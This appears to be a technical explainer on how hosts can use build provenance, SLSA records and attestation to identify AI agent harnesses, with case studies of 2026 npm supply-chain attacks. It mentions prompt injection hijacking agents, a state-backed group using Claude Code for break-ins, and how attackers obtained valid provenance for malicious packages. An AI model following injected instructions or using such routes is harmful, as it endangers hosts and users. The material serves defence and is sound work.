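# Using build provenance and attestation to identify autonomous AI agents on hosted infrastructure

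## What a host needs to identify

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools with little or no human direction. Agents run on machines and use services that belong to other people. A *host* is whoever supplies the computing or the service that an agent uses, such as a company that rents out servers, a platform that runs packaged programs for its customers, a registry from which developers download software, or a website. Hosts now encounter agents constantly. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other firms, is automated, and that agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

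Software engineers can already check where a program came from and what a computer has loaded. A build system can issue a signed record of a program's source code, other people can rebuild the program and compare results, and security hardware can report on the software in a machine. Engineers developed these methods to catch tampering. An agent consists of more than one thing, so how much these methods help a host tell which agents it is dealing with depends on what exactly the host is trying to identify.

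### The parts of an agent runtime

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It is not an agent, because it has no lasting loop, no memory between calls and no means of acting (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*). Ordinary software around the model, usually called the *harness*, supplies all three. Widely used harnesses include Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw, according to *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent skills under different models and harnesses.

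*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs as a program on the user's computer. This program, the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the local folder and a list of available tools, and sends it to a model over the internet. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The harness and its tools, not the model, carry out every action the agent takes on the user's computer.

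An *agent runtime* is a running harness together with its configuration, credentials, tools and connection to a model. In Codex, the configuration is a settings file that can, among other things, give the model server's address and add standing instructions. The credentials include whatever the harness sends to that server to prove it is authorized to use it. Some tools come with the harness, and the user adds others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

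Definitions of "harness" and "scaffold" vary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and calls the added tools and memory a "scaffold". Gertler and colleagues treat the two as one, since a running harness keeps reassembling the scaffold. They divide the combined system into eight functions, including planning, memory, sandboxing (technical limits on what the agent can reach) and permissions (what it may do inside those limits without asking). The combined system excludes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

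Neither the model nor the harness identifies the system on its own. On a mobile-app programming benchmark that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, another coding harness. Knowing that a system runs Claude is therefore not enough, and neither is knowing that it runs OpenCode, since a harness may work with many models. Gertler and colleagues want developers to record the model and harness together, and to record them again as they change, because agents can edit their own tools and settings during a run. Bolin notes that an MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. The harness file a host has approved can therefore stay the same while the model and tools it uses change.

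### Why the model is usually somewhere else

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which their makers keep private and sell by the request. Relying on another company's model is also practical, because a large model needs racks of specialised chips, while a harness will run on a laptop.

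Gcore, a cloud company that offers hosting for OpenClaw, gives each account its own virtual machine (a software-defined computer inside a larger one) and its own key for calling a model. The agent has full control of the virtual machine but no access to the company's internal network or other customers' machines. Evidence about what the virtual machine loaded would cover the harness but not the model.

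The arrangement is easy to change. Codex works with any server that offers the same interface as OpenAI's, as Bolin explains, so an operator can redirect it with a line in the settings file. An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model can run both the agent software and the model on private hardware. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in their work on detecting AI-run cyberattacks, single out this set-up as especially worrying because no model company or cloud provider can then notice anything.

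### What each kind of host can see

A server provider knows its customer's account name, payment details, rented hardware and hours of use, and it can see how much data flows to which addresses. It does not ordinarily read the customer's code or files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that existing billing records and metadata cover the core indicators a regulator would want, but that each provider holds only its own records, which leaves a large gap. That paper is about heavy AI computing, such as training runs. A harness that calls a remote model is a small program on a cheap machine, so its billing record looks much like a small web shop's.

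A container platform can inspect more. A *container* is an isolated running program bundled with the other software it needs, and the platform starts it from a stored template called an *image*. Because the platform holds the image, it can check the image against a list or look for a signature. But the image may not contain the harness. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents, describes harnesses that start a container from an image, run tool calls inside it and remove it when the task ends. A platform that hosts only such containers could have perfect records of every image without ever receiving a copy of the harness.

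Registries are in the opposite position. A registry has the file and knows which account uploaded it, often before anybody runs it. It can't track a copy after download, and download counts are a poor guide to how many copies are running, where, or for whom.

A website operator has the least information. It receives requests, each with a network address and a label that the sending software chose for itself, and has no file to examine. The user behind the agent is also hidden. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that servers see "intermediaries that strip user visibility". Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 7 had published stable labels and address ranges that a site could check. Six used labels resembling those of the Chrome browser. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

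The company that runs the model often sees more of an agent's behaviour than any of these parties, because every prompt and every requested tool call passes through its machines.

### Recognising, admitting, tracing

When a host speaks of identifying agents it may have any of three tasks in mind. They call for different evidence.

*Recognition* means telling that a piece of software is an agent harness at all. This is difficult because a harness opens connections, starts other programs and writes files, as many other programs do. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that a detector can't pick out an agent just by watching which programs start and what they connect to. Each agent can have a "behavioural twin", which does all the same things but contacts a service that doesn't use AI. They tested this on a Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and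 9 harmless workloads, repeating each five times. Two detection rules that relied on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which does not rely on behaviour alone, flagged no twins and caught every agent in most of its runs. They call the test too small to rank detectors. It also took place on the computer where the agents ran, and a server provider or a website does not normally have that access.

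*Admission* means letting in approved versions and refusing or restricting everything else, usually with an *allowlist* of approved software or identities. The host only has to check whether a program is on the list, not work out what an unknown program is. This check is limited because a version number or file comparison identifies only the harness as shipped. Gertler and colleagues also want a record of the configuration at the start of each run, material changes during it and the state at the end. Going by its public documentation, Claude Code does not produce those run-level records in the form they propose.

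*Tracing* means getting from a running copy to someone who can answer for it. Reid and colleagues state the principle that each agent should have an identifiable party responsible for its actions. Files are weak evidence of who that party is, because every user of a popular harness may have the same file. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of identity that people tend to confuse: the model, the configured agent, the particular running process (the "workload") and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. A workload credential can tell those processes apart, but only the delegated authority leads back to a person or organisation with legal standing. In practice that link is often missing. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared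 keys, in which case an investigator could trace an agent only to the group of people who had its key.

### Three agents a host might meet

Suppose first that the agent comes from a known vendor and cooperates. The vendor publishes its software through an official channel and may also sign the agent's web requests, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Agent. The host can then do all three tasks fairly easily, at least as far as identifying the vendor, but it may need the vendor's help to find the individual user.

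Build provenance does not show whether someone has hijacked or misused an approved agent. Hijacking can happen through *prompt injection*, in which the model follows instructions contained in text that the agent reads, such as a web page. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can do this, or steal credentials, without changing the model, and the harness file need not change either. In cases of misuse, the customer is the attacker. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a case from September 2025 in which Anthropic detected a group, in its assessment Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude Code to attempt break-ins at roughly 30 organisations. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic could see the campaign because it ran the model, but a flawless record of how it built Claude Code would not have distinguished this customer from a programmer fixing bugs.

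The remaining case is a privately run copy that presents no identity. Someone downloads an open-source harness, perhaps alters it, connects it to a model of their choice and starts it on a rented server or at home. Most people who do this mean no harm. Reid and colleagues describe consumers running OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes, without needing permission from an employer's risk department. An attacker can take the same steps, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents on attacker-hosted models to go unidentified in most cases, whatever identification scheme the rest of the industry adopts.

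Being able to identify cooperating agents mostly doesn't help a host identify anonymous ones. The methods depend on someone choosing to publish a key, sign a request or keep a build record, and the person running an anonymous copy can decline to do so. A trial in which a host correctly identified 99% of cooperating agents would therefore give no estimate of its success with anonymous ones. The host also can't assume that an agent is malicious because it doesn't identify itself. At the end of 2025, 23 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index published no stable label and address range, and those were commercial products from established companies.

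Mittelsteadt and colleagues make a reasonable case for having willing operators identify their agents. If a host can set known agents aside, it has less unexplained automation to investigate, and it may notice when a known agent starts to behave oddly. But this identification needs wide adoption before it helps much, and it doesn't make whoever runs an anonymous copy any easier to find.

### Digests, signatures and two meanings of "attestation"

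The technical methods involve a few terms that are easiest to understand with a single file as an example, such as the installable version of a harness.

A *digest* is a short value that anyone can compute from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 function gives a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, and changing any part of the file changes the digest. Two files with the same digest are for practical purposes the same file. A *signature* is a value that someone computes from the content with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. The content may still be harmful, and someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

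*Build provenance* is a record of which source code, build system and inputs produced a file. Build systems sign this record so that readers can tell who issued it. A *reproducible build* gives the same file, bit for bit, when someone else repeats it from the same source and instructions, so an outsider can compare digests instead of relying only on the build system's record. In *remote attestation*, a machine provides signed evidence about the software it loaded, and another party checks that evidence.

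The term "attestation" is confusing because engineers use it both for statements about a file and for statements about what is running. A *build attestation* is a signed statement about a file, most often its provenance, and it stays the same regardless of how many machines run the file. *Remote attestation* concerns one machine and what it loaded. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents on a container platform, uses the term in both senses. The "attestations" attached to an agent's card (a small identity document that it shows to other agents) concern how an automated build produced the card, while "workload attestation" concerns a program that is running now. Workload attestation therefore belongs with remote attestation, although it is a software check by the platform and need not involve security hardware.

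A host can easily have a passing runtime check without reliable provenance, or the reverse. Red Hat gives the example of an attacker who replaces an agent's card in storage with a malicious one. The runtime check still passes because the program serving the card is genuine. In the reverse case, a vendor's build record is accurate, but the machine is running a different file.

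## Checking where a harness was built

A host that wants to admit only approved versions of a harness has to connect the harness file to the vendor's source code. Build provenance lets the host do this with one rule for every release, such as "built by this vendor's release process from this repository". The host could instead keep a list of approved digests, but it would have to update the list with each release.

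npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages), the container company Docker and Kubernetes (an open-source system for running containers across many machines) all use a record format from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA. This is an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user.

### From source code to signed record

Suppose an invented company, Example Labs, releases version 2.4.0 of its harness, Heron. The developers keep the source code in a public repository on GitHub, which stores code and runs builds. The repository also holds a *workflow*, a file of instructions for building and publishing a release. When the developers mark version 2.4.0 as ready, GitHub starts a temporary machine, fetches the source at one exact revision (a *commit*) and follows the workflow to produce an installable file. The build system computes the file's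 digest and writes a record that links the digest to the source, the builder and the inputs.

The record then needs a signature. Traditionally, a developer would sign with a private key and guard it against theft for years, and Red Hat observes that most teams avoid this work by not signing at all. Sigstore, a public signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. The running workflow gets a short-lived token from GitHub that identifies the workflow. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that ties a new signing key to that workflow. The workflow signs the record and discards the key. The signature, certificate and provenance go into a public log that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones.

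The certificate will have expired long before most hosts see the file. The log entry makes up for this by showing when the file was signed. Example Labs can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. Nobody reviews the software before it is logged, so an entry is no sign of quality.

### What the record contains

A shortened record for Heron might look like this, with names in place of full web addresses:

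```
subject
    name                  heron-2.4.0.tgz
    sha256                9c41d0...52e7
buildDefinition
    buildType             GitHub Actions workflow
    externalParameters
        repository        example-labs/heron
        ref               tag v2.4.0
        workflow          release.yml
    resolvedDependencies
        source            example-labs/heron
        gitCommit         b83f6a...0d19
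runDetails
    builder               GitHub-hosted machine
    invocationId          run 48213
    startedOn             2026-11-12 09:14:05
    finishedOn            2026-11-12 09:21:40
```

The *subject* is the file the record describes. Its digest matters more than its name, since anyone can rename a file. The *buildType* defines how to interpret the fields below it.

The *externalParameters* are choices that someone outside the build platform made, in this case the repository, the version tag and the workflow file. A host has to check these, because whoever started the build could have pointed it at other code. SLSA also has an optional field for settings that the platform chose, which the host need not check because it already trusts the platform.

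The *resolvedDependencies* field lists what the build fetched, with a digest or commit for each item where possible. Recording the commit as well as the tag is useful because a project can later move the tag to different code. The list may be incomplete, since a build script can download a file that the platform doesn't detect, and SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest level.

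The *builder* is the platform, including the people and hardware behind it, that the host trusts to have run the build faithfully and recorded it correctly. The run number and times mainly help investigators find the right logs.

Some of these values deserve more confidence than others. Docker's *SLSA definitions* explains how BuildKit, Docker's tool for building container images, fills in the fields. When BuildKit fetches source from a remote repository, it records the address and digest itself. For source in a local folder, the person running the build can supply a repository and revision, which BuildKit adds to the record without checking. Docker warns that these values "can't be trusted". The same person can also set the builder's name. A valid signature on the record doesn't show that the values are true, so the host needs to know which ones the build platform determined itself.

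### What the host compares

SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* describes two steps for the host. First, the host confirms that the record is genuine and belongs to the file. It computes the file's digest, compares it with the record's subject, verifies the signature and checks that the signer is allowed to sign for the builder. Google, for instance, can sign for its own build service but not for GitHub's. Second, the host compares the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with the values it expected. The check should fail if the record has a parameter that the host doesn't recognise.

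The host therefore needs to know what a build record should contain before it can check one. It can accept the first version of Heron it sees and raise an alarm if a later record differs. Example Labs can also tell the host what to expect, over a channel that an impostor can't use. In the Go programming language, a package's name is the location of its source repository, so the host already knows the most important thing to expect, which is where the source should come from.

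The expectations that a build is checked against also need protection. *Witness* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source tool that records and signs build steps, then checks them against a signed policy file. The tool's tutorial signs the policy with the same key as the build. Pogorelec writes that this is fine for a demonstration, but that in production anyone who stole the key could write both the evidence and the policy used to judge it.

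A check can also end without a clear answer. VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations*, part of a guide to the Bazel build tool, includes a small verifier and nine test records. The verifier accepts one record and rejects six, for reasons such as a digest that doesn't match the file, an unapproved builder or a signer with no authority to vouch for that builder. It returns "unknown" for the other two, whose producer had marked the evidence as incomplete, and VirtusLab stresses that this result is not a weaker kind of pass.

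These SLSA comparisons are meant to protect against an attacker who can start builds and upload packages but cannot change the vendor's source code or get inside its trusted systems. An attacker who controls the release pipeline can still give malicious software a valid record.

### Build levels

A passing check is stronger evidence when the build record is harder to forge. SLSA's *Build* track defines three levels.

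At L1, a build has a record of its source, build process and main inputs, but the record may be incomplete and doesn't have to be signed. SLSA calls L1 "trivial to bypass or forge". The record still helps catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from a commit missing from the public repository.

At L2 the build runs on a hosted platform instead of a developer's computer, and the platform generates and signs the record. The host can then detect later changes to the file or the record. Forging the record now takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. According to SLSA, L2 should deter unsophisticated attackers and people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

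L3 adds protection against tampering during the build, mostly through isolation. SLSA requires the platform to run every build in a fresh environment, so that nothing left by an earlier build can influence it. Builds that run at the same time must not be able to affect each other, even within the same project. A build must not be able to add false entries to a cache of saved results that other builds reuse. If the platform opens a service that lets someone influence a build remotely, the record must include those interactions as external parameters.

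L3 also requires that the customer's build steps have no access to the signing key. A workflow that holds the key in the same environment as those steps would not qualify, even if the key is short-lived. The customer's steps may supply the names and digests of the output files, but the platform must generate or verify everything else in the record.

Even so, L3 guarantees only that a "well-intentioned build runs securely". It does not forbid a careless build that hands part of the work to an outside machine, and it does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform. The level also applies only to the harness, not to the packages inside it, so an L3 harness may contain components with no provenance.

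The host keeps its own table of builders and the highest level to which it trusts each one, because the record alone doesn't establish the level. If a builder claims L3 and the host is unconvinced, the host can treat that builder's records as L2.

### Trusted publishing

Developers often distribute harnesses through package registries, which differ in how much evidence they have of a file's origin. Linux distributions such as Debian build packages on their own machines, from source that vetted packagers upload. Registries for programming languages accept finished files from anyone with an account, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*. If such a registry signs a file, the signature shows that the download matches the upload. A thief who uploads a file with a stolen access token gets the same signature as the real developer.

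*Trusted publishing* removes the need for a stored token. Example Labs would tell the registry once which repository and workflow may publish Heron. Each time the workflow runs, it presents a short-lived identity from GitHub, which the registry checks before accepting the upload. An attacker has no long-lived token to steal, but one who takes over the workflow can still publish through it.

The registry must also be sure it has the right repository. A security report showed that npm tied these permissions to a repository's name rather than its permanent ID. Since October 2026, npm has cancelled any such permission that goes unvalidated for 48 hours.

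Trusted publishing makes provenance easy to produce, but a registry can offer one without the other. npm has generated provenance by default for trusted publishing since July 2025, when the build runs on GitHub or GitLab. In April 2026, it began accepting CircleCI, another build service, as a trusted publisher, but without provenance.

PyPI, the main Python registry, mostly carries a different statement called a *publish attestation*, which identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. Nesbitt found that version 26.2.2 of pip, Python's package installer, had a single publish attestation and no SLSA build record. A host could learn from that attestation who uploaded the file, but not what inputs went into the build, which a SLSA record would describe. PyPI's rules also allow attestations to arrive after the file, so a host that finds none may need to check again later.

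### What a host can find for actual harnesses

OpenAI has published both provenance and signatures for Codex. In a September 2025 release note, it told users that they should now see a provenance badge on Codex's npm page. It later changed its release process to sign the Linux version with Sigstore. The developer who proposed the change reasoned that Linux, unlike Windows and Mac, has no central signing authority, and that with Sigstore the team wouldn't need to create a private key.

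For other harnesses, what a host can expect depends largely on the registry and on how the vendor publishes:

| Harness and channel | Evidence | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, npm package | Build provenance | September 2025 | OpenAI |
| Codex, Linux program | Sigstore signature | After September 2025 | OpenAI |
| Any harness on npm, with trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab | Build provenance by default, plus npm's signed statement that it published the file | October 2026 | Nesbitt |
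| Any harness on PyPI, with trusted publishing and PyPI's standard GitHub upload tool | Publish attestation by default | October 2026 | Nesbitt |

Provenance belongs to a particular file, so the badge from September 2025 doesn't cover the Codex version that a customer installs today. The host has to look up that version's provenance. The npm command for this is `npm audit signatures`, which GitLab's *Use Sigstore for keyless signing and verification* recommends to people who install packages.

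A missing provenance record can have an innocent explanation. When npm introduced provenance in April 2023, it required the build to come from a public repository whose address matched the one listed in the package. A vendor that kept its harness's source private could not meet that requirement, however careful its release process.

### One signed verdict in place of many records

Checking Heron takes one set of expectations, but a container platform whose customers run images from hundreds of projects needs hundreds of sets and has to keep them up to date.

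Kubernetes faced this problem with its public registry of container images. The project already signed its images, but the signature showed only that an image had passed through the official publishing process, not how it was built or from what source. Provenance could supply that information, but Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) points out that users would have to know, for every project, who builds the image, which identity signs the record, which builder it should name and which repository it should come from. The post concludes that "in practice few people do it". Nesbitt mentions related research on 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which identified complicated implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles to adoption.

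In October 2026 the Kubernetes project announced a way for users to rely on one check. When its publishing tool copies an image to the registry, the tool verifies the image's provenance and signs a *verification summary* with the result. A user then needs to know only the identity that signs the summaries and the name of the checker. Kubernetes provides a command that confirms that the summary comes from the expected checker, the result is "PASSED", and the image has reached at least L1. Summaries cover images from releases since a test version of Kubernetes 1.38. A host that wants protection against tampering has to require L2 or L3, which the summary lists if the image has reached it.

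SLSA's *Verification summary* defines the format. A summary includes the file's digest, the checker's name, the time of the check, the policy applied, the result and the level reached. It can also list how many of the file's dependencies reached each level. The checker can leave out the underlying records, so a vendor can keep its build details confidential and still show that somebody examined them. That could suit vendors of closed-source harnesses, although the host would depend entirely on the checker's judgement because it could not examine the evidence itself. Google Cloud publishes verification summaries for the operating system images behind its Kubernetes service.

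### Four programs under one rule

A hypothetical container platform wants to admit Heron and track where it runs. Its staff know from Heron's documentation that it is an agent harness. They accept a file as Heron if its record is valid and shows that GitHub built the file from Example Labs' repository using the release workflow. Four customers then submit different software.

One customer installs the official release of Heron 2.4.0. The digest matches the record, the signature verifies, and the repository and workflow are the expected ones, so the check passes. To the extent that the platform trusts GitHub's build service, it can conclude that Example Labs' release workflow built this file from the listed commit. It can label the program as an agent harness only because its staff already knew what Heron was.

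Another customer installs the same release and changes the settings. The customer gives the agent standing instructions to scan other companies' servers, adds a tool that lets it open network connections, and redirects its requests to a model that the customer runs privately. The settings are in a separate file, so Heron's digest stays the same and the check still passes. The platform can tell that this is official Heron, but not what the agent will do, which model it uses or who is giving it work. If the customer packs Heron and the settings into a new container image, the image has its own digest and Heron's record doesn't apply to it. The platform would have to look inside the image for the Heron file, which would still pass.

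The next customer downloads Heron's public source code and compiles it at home without changing it. Compilers often add details such as the time or a folder name to their output, so the new file probably has a different digest. No record matches it, so the check finds no valid provenance. The platform may conclude only that it can't link this file to an approved build, not that the program is dangerous or even that it behaves differently from the official release. If the customer had instead copied the source to a personal GitHub repository and built it there, the file could have a valid record that lists the personal repository instead of the official one. The platform would still refuse to treat the file as official Heron, but it would know where to find the source.

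The last customer brings a photo-resizing program, built at L3, with a flawless provenance record. It fails the Heron rule because it comes from a different repository, but it would pass a looser rule that required only valid provenance. Either way, the platform may conclude that the file came from the repository in the record, but it still wouldn't know whether the program was an agent. An unfamiliar agent harness with good provenance would give the same result, so somebody would have to read the source or the documentation to tell the two apart. The record helps with that by identifying the exact commit to read.

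A host can use build provenance to learn where a file came from, but not whether the file is an agent, how it is configured or who is running it. The standard record has no fields for these things. SLSA lets build platforms add their own fields, and one could label the file as an agent. VirtusLab discusses a similar idea for recording the location of the build machine, and its objection applies here too. If the software being built can fill in the field, the signature shows only that somebody made the claim. A vendor with a reputation to protect would probably fill it in truthfully, but someone hiding an agent would leave it blank.

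### Signing the agent's own description

An agent card is a claim of this kind. It describes a program to other agents as an agent and lists its skills. A check on the running program can miss a replaced card, so Red Hat proposes giving the card the same kind of signed record used for software files.

The developer adds a step to the build workflow that signs the card through Sigstore and attaches the source repository, commit and workflow. When Rossoctl, Red Hat's experimental system for managing agents on Kubernetes, reads the card, it verifies the signature, checks that the signer is the expected repository and workflow, and confirms that the signing is in the public log. Administrators can see which cards have provenance and look up the log entries. A trial mode reports failures without blocking anything, so a team can see what would break before turning on enforcement.

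A host can learn from a signed card that the developer describes the program as an agent, which it could not learn from Heron's build record. But Red Hat acknowledges that neither the card's provenance nor the runtime check proves that an agent has the skills it claims. A card signed at build time also wouldn't reflect instructions or tools that a customer added later.

The enforcement also has a large exception. When it is turned on, Rossoctl blocks a card whose signature fails but still lets through a card with no Sigstore signature. Red Hat chose this so that organisations could move existing agents over gradually. While the exception lasts, the signature check can't stop someone from replacing a signed card with an unsigned one, and it puts no pressure on developers who would rather not sign.

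## When a valid build record accompanies malicious software

A provenance check protects a host only while attackers stay outside the vendor's release process. In 2026 attackers got inside several times, and npm distributed malicious packages with genuine build records. The known failures are of three kinds, which often need different remedies: an attacker can subvert the build system during a legitimate release, misuse an account or workflow that has permission to publish, or exploit an identity rule that matches the wrong party.

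### TanStack: a subverted build

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. At least one of its packages has more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to the security company Socket, as cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package.

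Installing any of them ran malware that collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and server login keys, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory. The malware also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. It eventually spread to more than 170 packages.

The attacker used a TanStack workflow that ran code proposed by outsiders to plant malicious code in a cache. The release workflow read the same cache, and when it next ran, the planted code took the workflow's identity token, which lasts a few minutes, and used it to publish the packages. The attacker did this without altering the publishing workflow or stealing a stored npm token, the long-lived secret that trusted publishing had removed.

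A host with a rule for TanStack like the one for Heron would have let all of this through. The digests matched and the signatures verified. The records correctly named GitHub's hosted builder, the TanStack/router repository and the release workflow on the main branch, so there was nothing false for the rule to reject. SLSA calls the records "indistinguishable from attestations on legitimate packages".

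Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test step caught a problem after the packages had gone out. This was the one clue outside the records, and a host could have found it by looking up the run number in the record. Standard checking tools don't do this, and a host that looked straight away might have found the run still in progress.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers rather than its own alerts. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) says the attack was discovered within 20 minutes. But the advisory, published almost five hours after the packages, describes their removal as still under way, partly because npm restricts withdrawing a version that other people's packages depend on.

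### Were the packages really L3?

According to several reports, the malicious packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest level. Infosecurity Magazine attributes this claim to the security company StepSecurity, which argued that provenance shows which pipeline produced a file but not "whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build level was too low. npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, which doesn't require isolation. The attack broke three L3 requirements: one build put false entries into another's cache, the build steps could reach the identity used for signing, and an earlier run influenced a later one. SLSA concludes that a platform that met L3 would have blocked this route.

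SLSA is right about the level, by its own published definition. But StepSecurity is still right on the broader point, which SLSA accepts, that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting record can undo the damage. The lesson for a host is to keep its table of builders accurate. A host that had listed npm's built-in provenance as L3 would have believed it was protected against this attack. If it had listed it as L2 and required L3, it would have refused the malicious versions, along with every legitimate package that had only npm's built-in provenance.

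An isolated builder also leaves some risks in place. On GitHub, a project currently reaches L3 by handing its build to a shared workflow that somebody else maintains. This gives the individual developer less power to interfere, but the host now depends on whoever controls the shared workflow. Isolation doesn't make the source code trustworthy either. SLSA doesn't assess whether a project has configured its workflows safely, so it didn't cover the mistake that first let the attacker in.

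Some of the repairs therefore had to come from GitHub and TanStack. In June 2026, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing shared caches and, by default, stopped workflows from fetching outsiders' code in the situations attackers most often exploit. TanStack turned off its caches, removed the risky workflow trigger and pinned every outside component in its workflows to an exact version. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack admitted it had been careless, since GitHub had warned about that trigger for years.

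An alert for packages published during failed runs would take less work, and SLSA estimates that it could have shortened the exposure by hours. The alert would miss an attacker whose code let the run finish normally. An independent rebuild from the same source would also have exposed the tampering, because the rebuilt file would have differed from the published one.

### Red Hat: a misused account

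On 1 June 2026, researchers found malware in packages that Red Hat publishes for the web interface of its Hybrid Cloud Console. Red Hat's final bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), lists 32 compromised packages. The attacker had used malware in an extension for the code editor VS Code to gain control of a GitHub account that could make changes in Red Hat's repositories. Red Hat dates the misuse of the account to 29 May and closed the incident on 17 June.

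The build system did what it was designed to do. The attacker avoided the review required for changes to the repositories' main branch by using the account to create short-lived branches, each containing a counterfeit release workflow with the real one's filename. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), by the security company BoostSecurity, explains that npm accepted the releases because it checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. An optional GitHub setting lets a project restrict publishing to certain branches. BoostSecurity could not see Red Hat's configuration, but inferred from the attacker's success that Red Hat had not used this setting.

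In this case the record did contain a warning, because the provenance for one malicious package named a branch that had a random-looking label and had existed for about a second. A host that checked only whether the package had valid provenance from Red Hat's repository would have accepted it. The platform in the Heron example would also have accepted it, because its rule covered the repository and workflow but not the branch or tag. SLSA's full procedure would have caught the package if the host had listed the branches or tags it expected.

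The account remained in use for about nine and a half hours on 1 June, and BoostSecurity traced three waves of malicious releases. A host that blocked the first known bad versions but kept trusting the pipeline would have admitted the next wave.

Red Hat found no compromised version in any of its products and did not expect customers to download these packages directly. Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026) counted roughly 80,000 downloads a week for the affected packages and concluded that the risk reached well beyond Red Hat. These assessments of the harm are compatible because Red Hat's bulletin concerns its own products and customers, while anyone can download packages from a public registry.

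Besides checking the branch, a host can ask for evidence of review. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a Source track, which records who made a change, whether the branch was protected and whether the required review took place. A host that demanded such a record would have refused packages built from an unreviewed temporary branch. This check is weaker for a project with one maintainer, who has nobody else to review changes, and a record of approval doesn't show that the reviewer understood the change. Requiring evidence of review would also have done little against the TanStack attack, because the malicious code entered through a cache rather than a change to the main branch.

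npm's *staged publishing*, introduced in May 2026, puts a person between the workflow and the public. A workflow can upload a release, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases, and it should also have stopped TanStack's, since the attacker there had the workflow's token and not a maintainer's login.

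The protection depends on how maintainers set it up and use it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* recommends that projects allow only staged releases, but a project can still permit direct ones. A package can have several publishing configurations, and a release needs to match only one, so a forgotten configuration that allows direct publishing would let a release skip the approval step the others require. A hurried maintainer may also approve a bad release, and an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer may be able to capture the approval.

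Because npm shows a version's approval history to the package's maintainers, an outside host can't readily write a rule that admits only staged releases.

npm is also moving workflows that still use stored tokens toward approval before publication. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), since September 2026 a project can create a token that can upload a release for approval but not publish it, and in January 2027 npm aims to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly.

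### The npm naming flaw: a rule that matched the wrong party

In the remaining kind of failure, an attacker publishes malicious software without breaking into a build system or stealing an account. Suppose Example Labs tells npm that the repository example-labs/heron may publish Heron, then renames its GitHub organisation before using that permission to release anything. A stranger could register the old name, create a repository called heron under it and publish a new version of Heron through that repository.

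Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm would have let anyone who took over a repository's old name publish its package. GitHub gives every repository a permanent ID number and includes it in the token that a workflow presents to npm, but npm compared only the name. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month in total. Bloom demonstrated the takeover only on its own packages and repositories. Golan Myers of Bloom said it is unknown whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

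A release published this way would have had valid provenance, naming the stranger's repository under its reused name. A host would have refused the release if it had updated its rule after the move, but accepted it if it had made the same mistake as npm and still expected the old name.

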